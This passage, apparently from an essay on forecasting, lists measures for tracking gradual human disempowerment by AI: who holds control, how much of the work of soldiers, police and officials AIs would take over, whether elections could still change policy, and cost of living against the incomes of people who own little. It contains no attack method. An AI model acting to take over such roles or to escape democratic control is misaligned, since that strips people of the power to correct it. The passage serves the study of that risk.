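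Humans could keep most of the control even in a dictatorship, so a forecast should also report how many people hold most of it. It should predict how much of the work of soldiers, police and officials AIs would do, who could give those AIs orders, and whether an election could still change a policy that AI companies wanted to keep. To distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, it should compare the prices of food, housing and energy with the incomes of people who own little.

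Forecasters would also need to give probabilities and dates for these measures. The most useful date would be the last point at which voters, workers and owners could still expect to reverse a decline.
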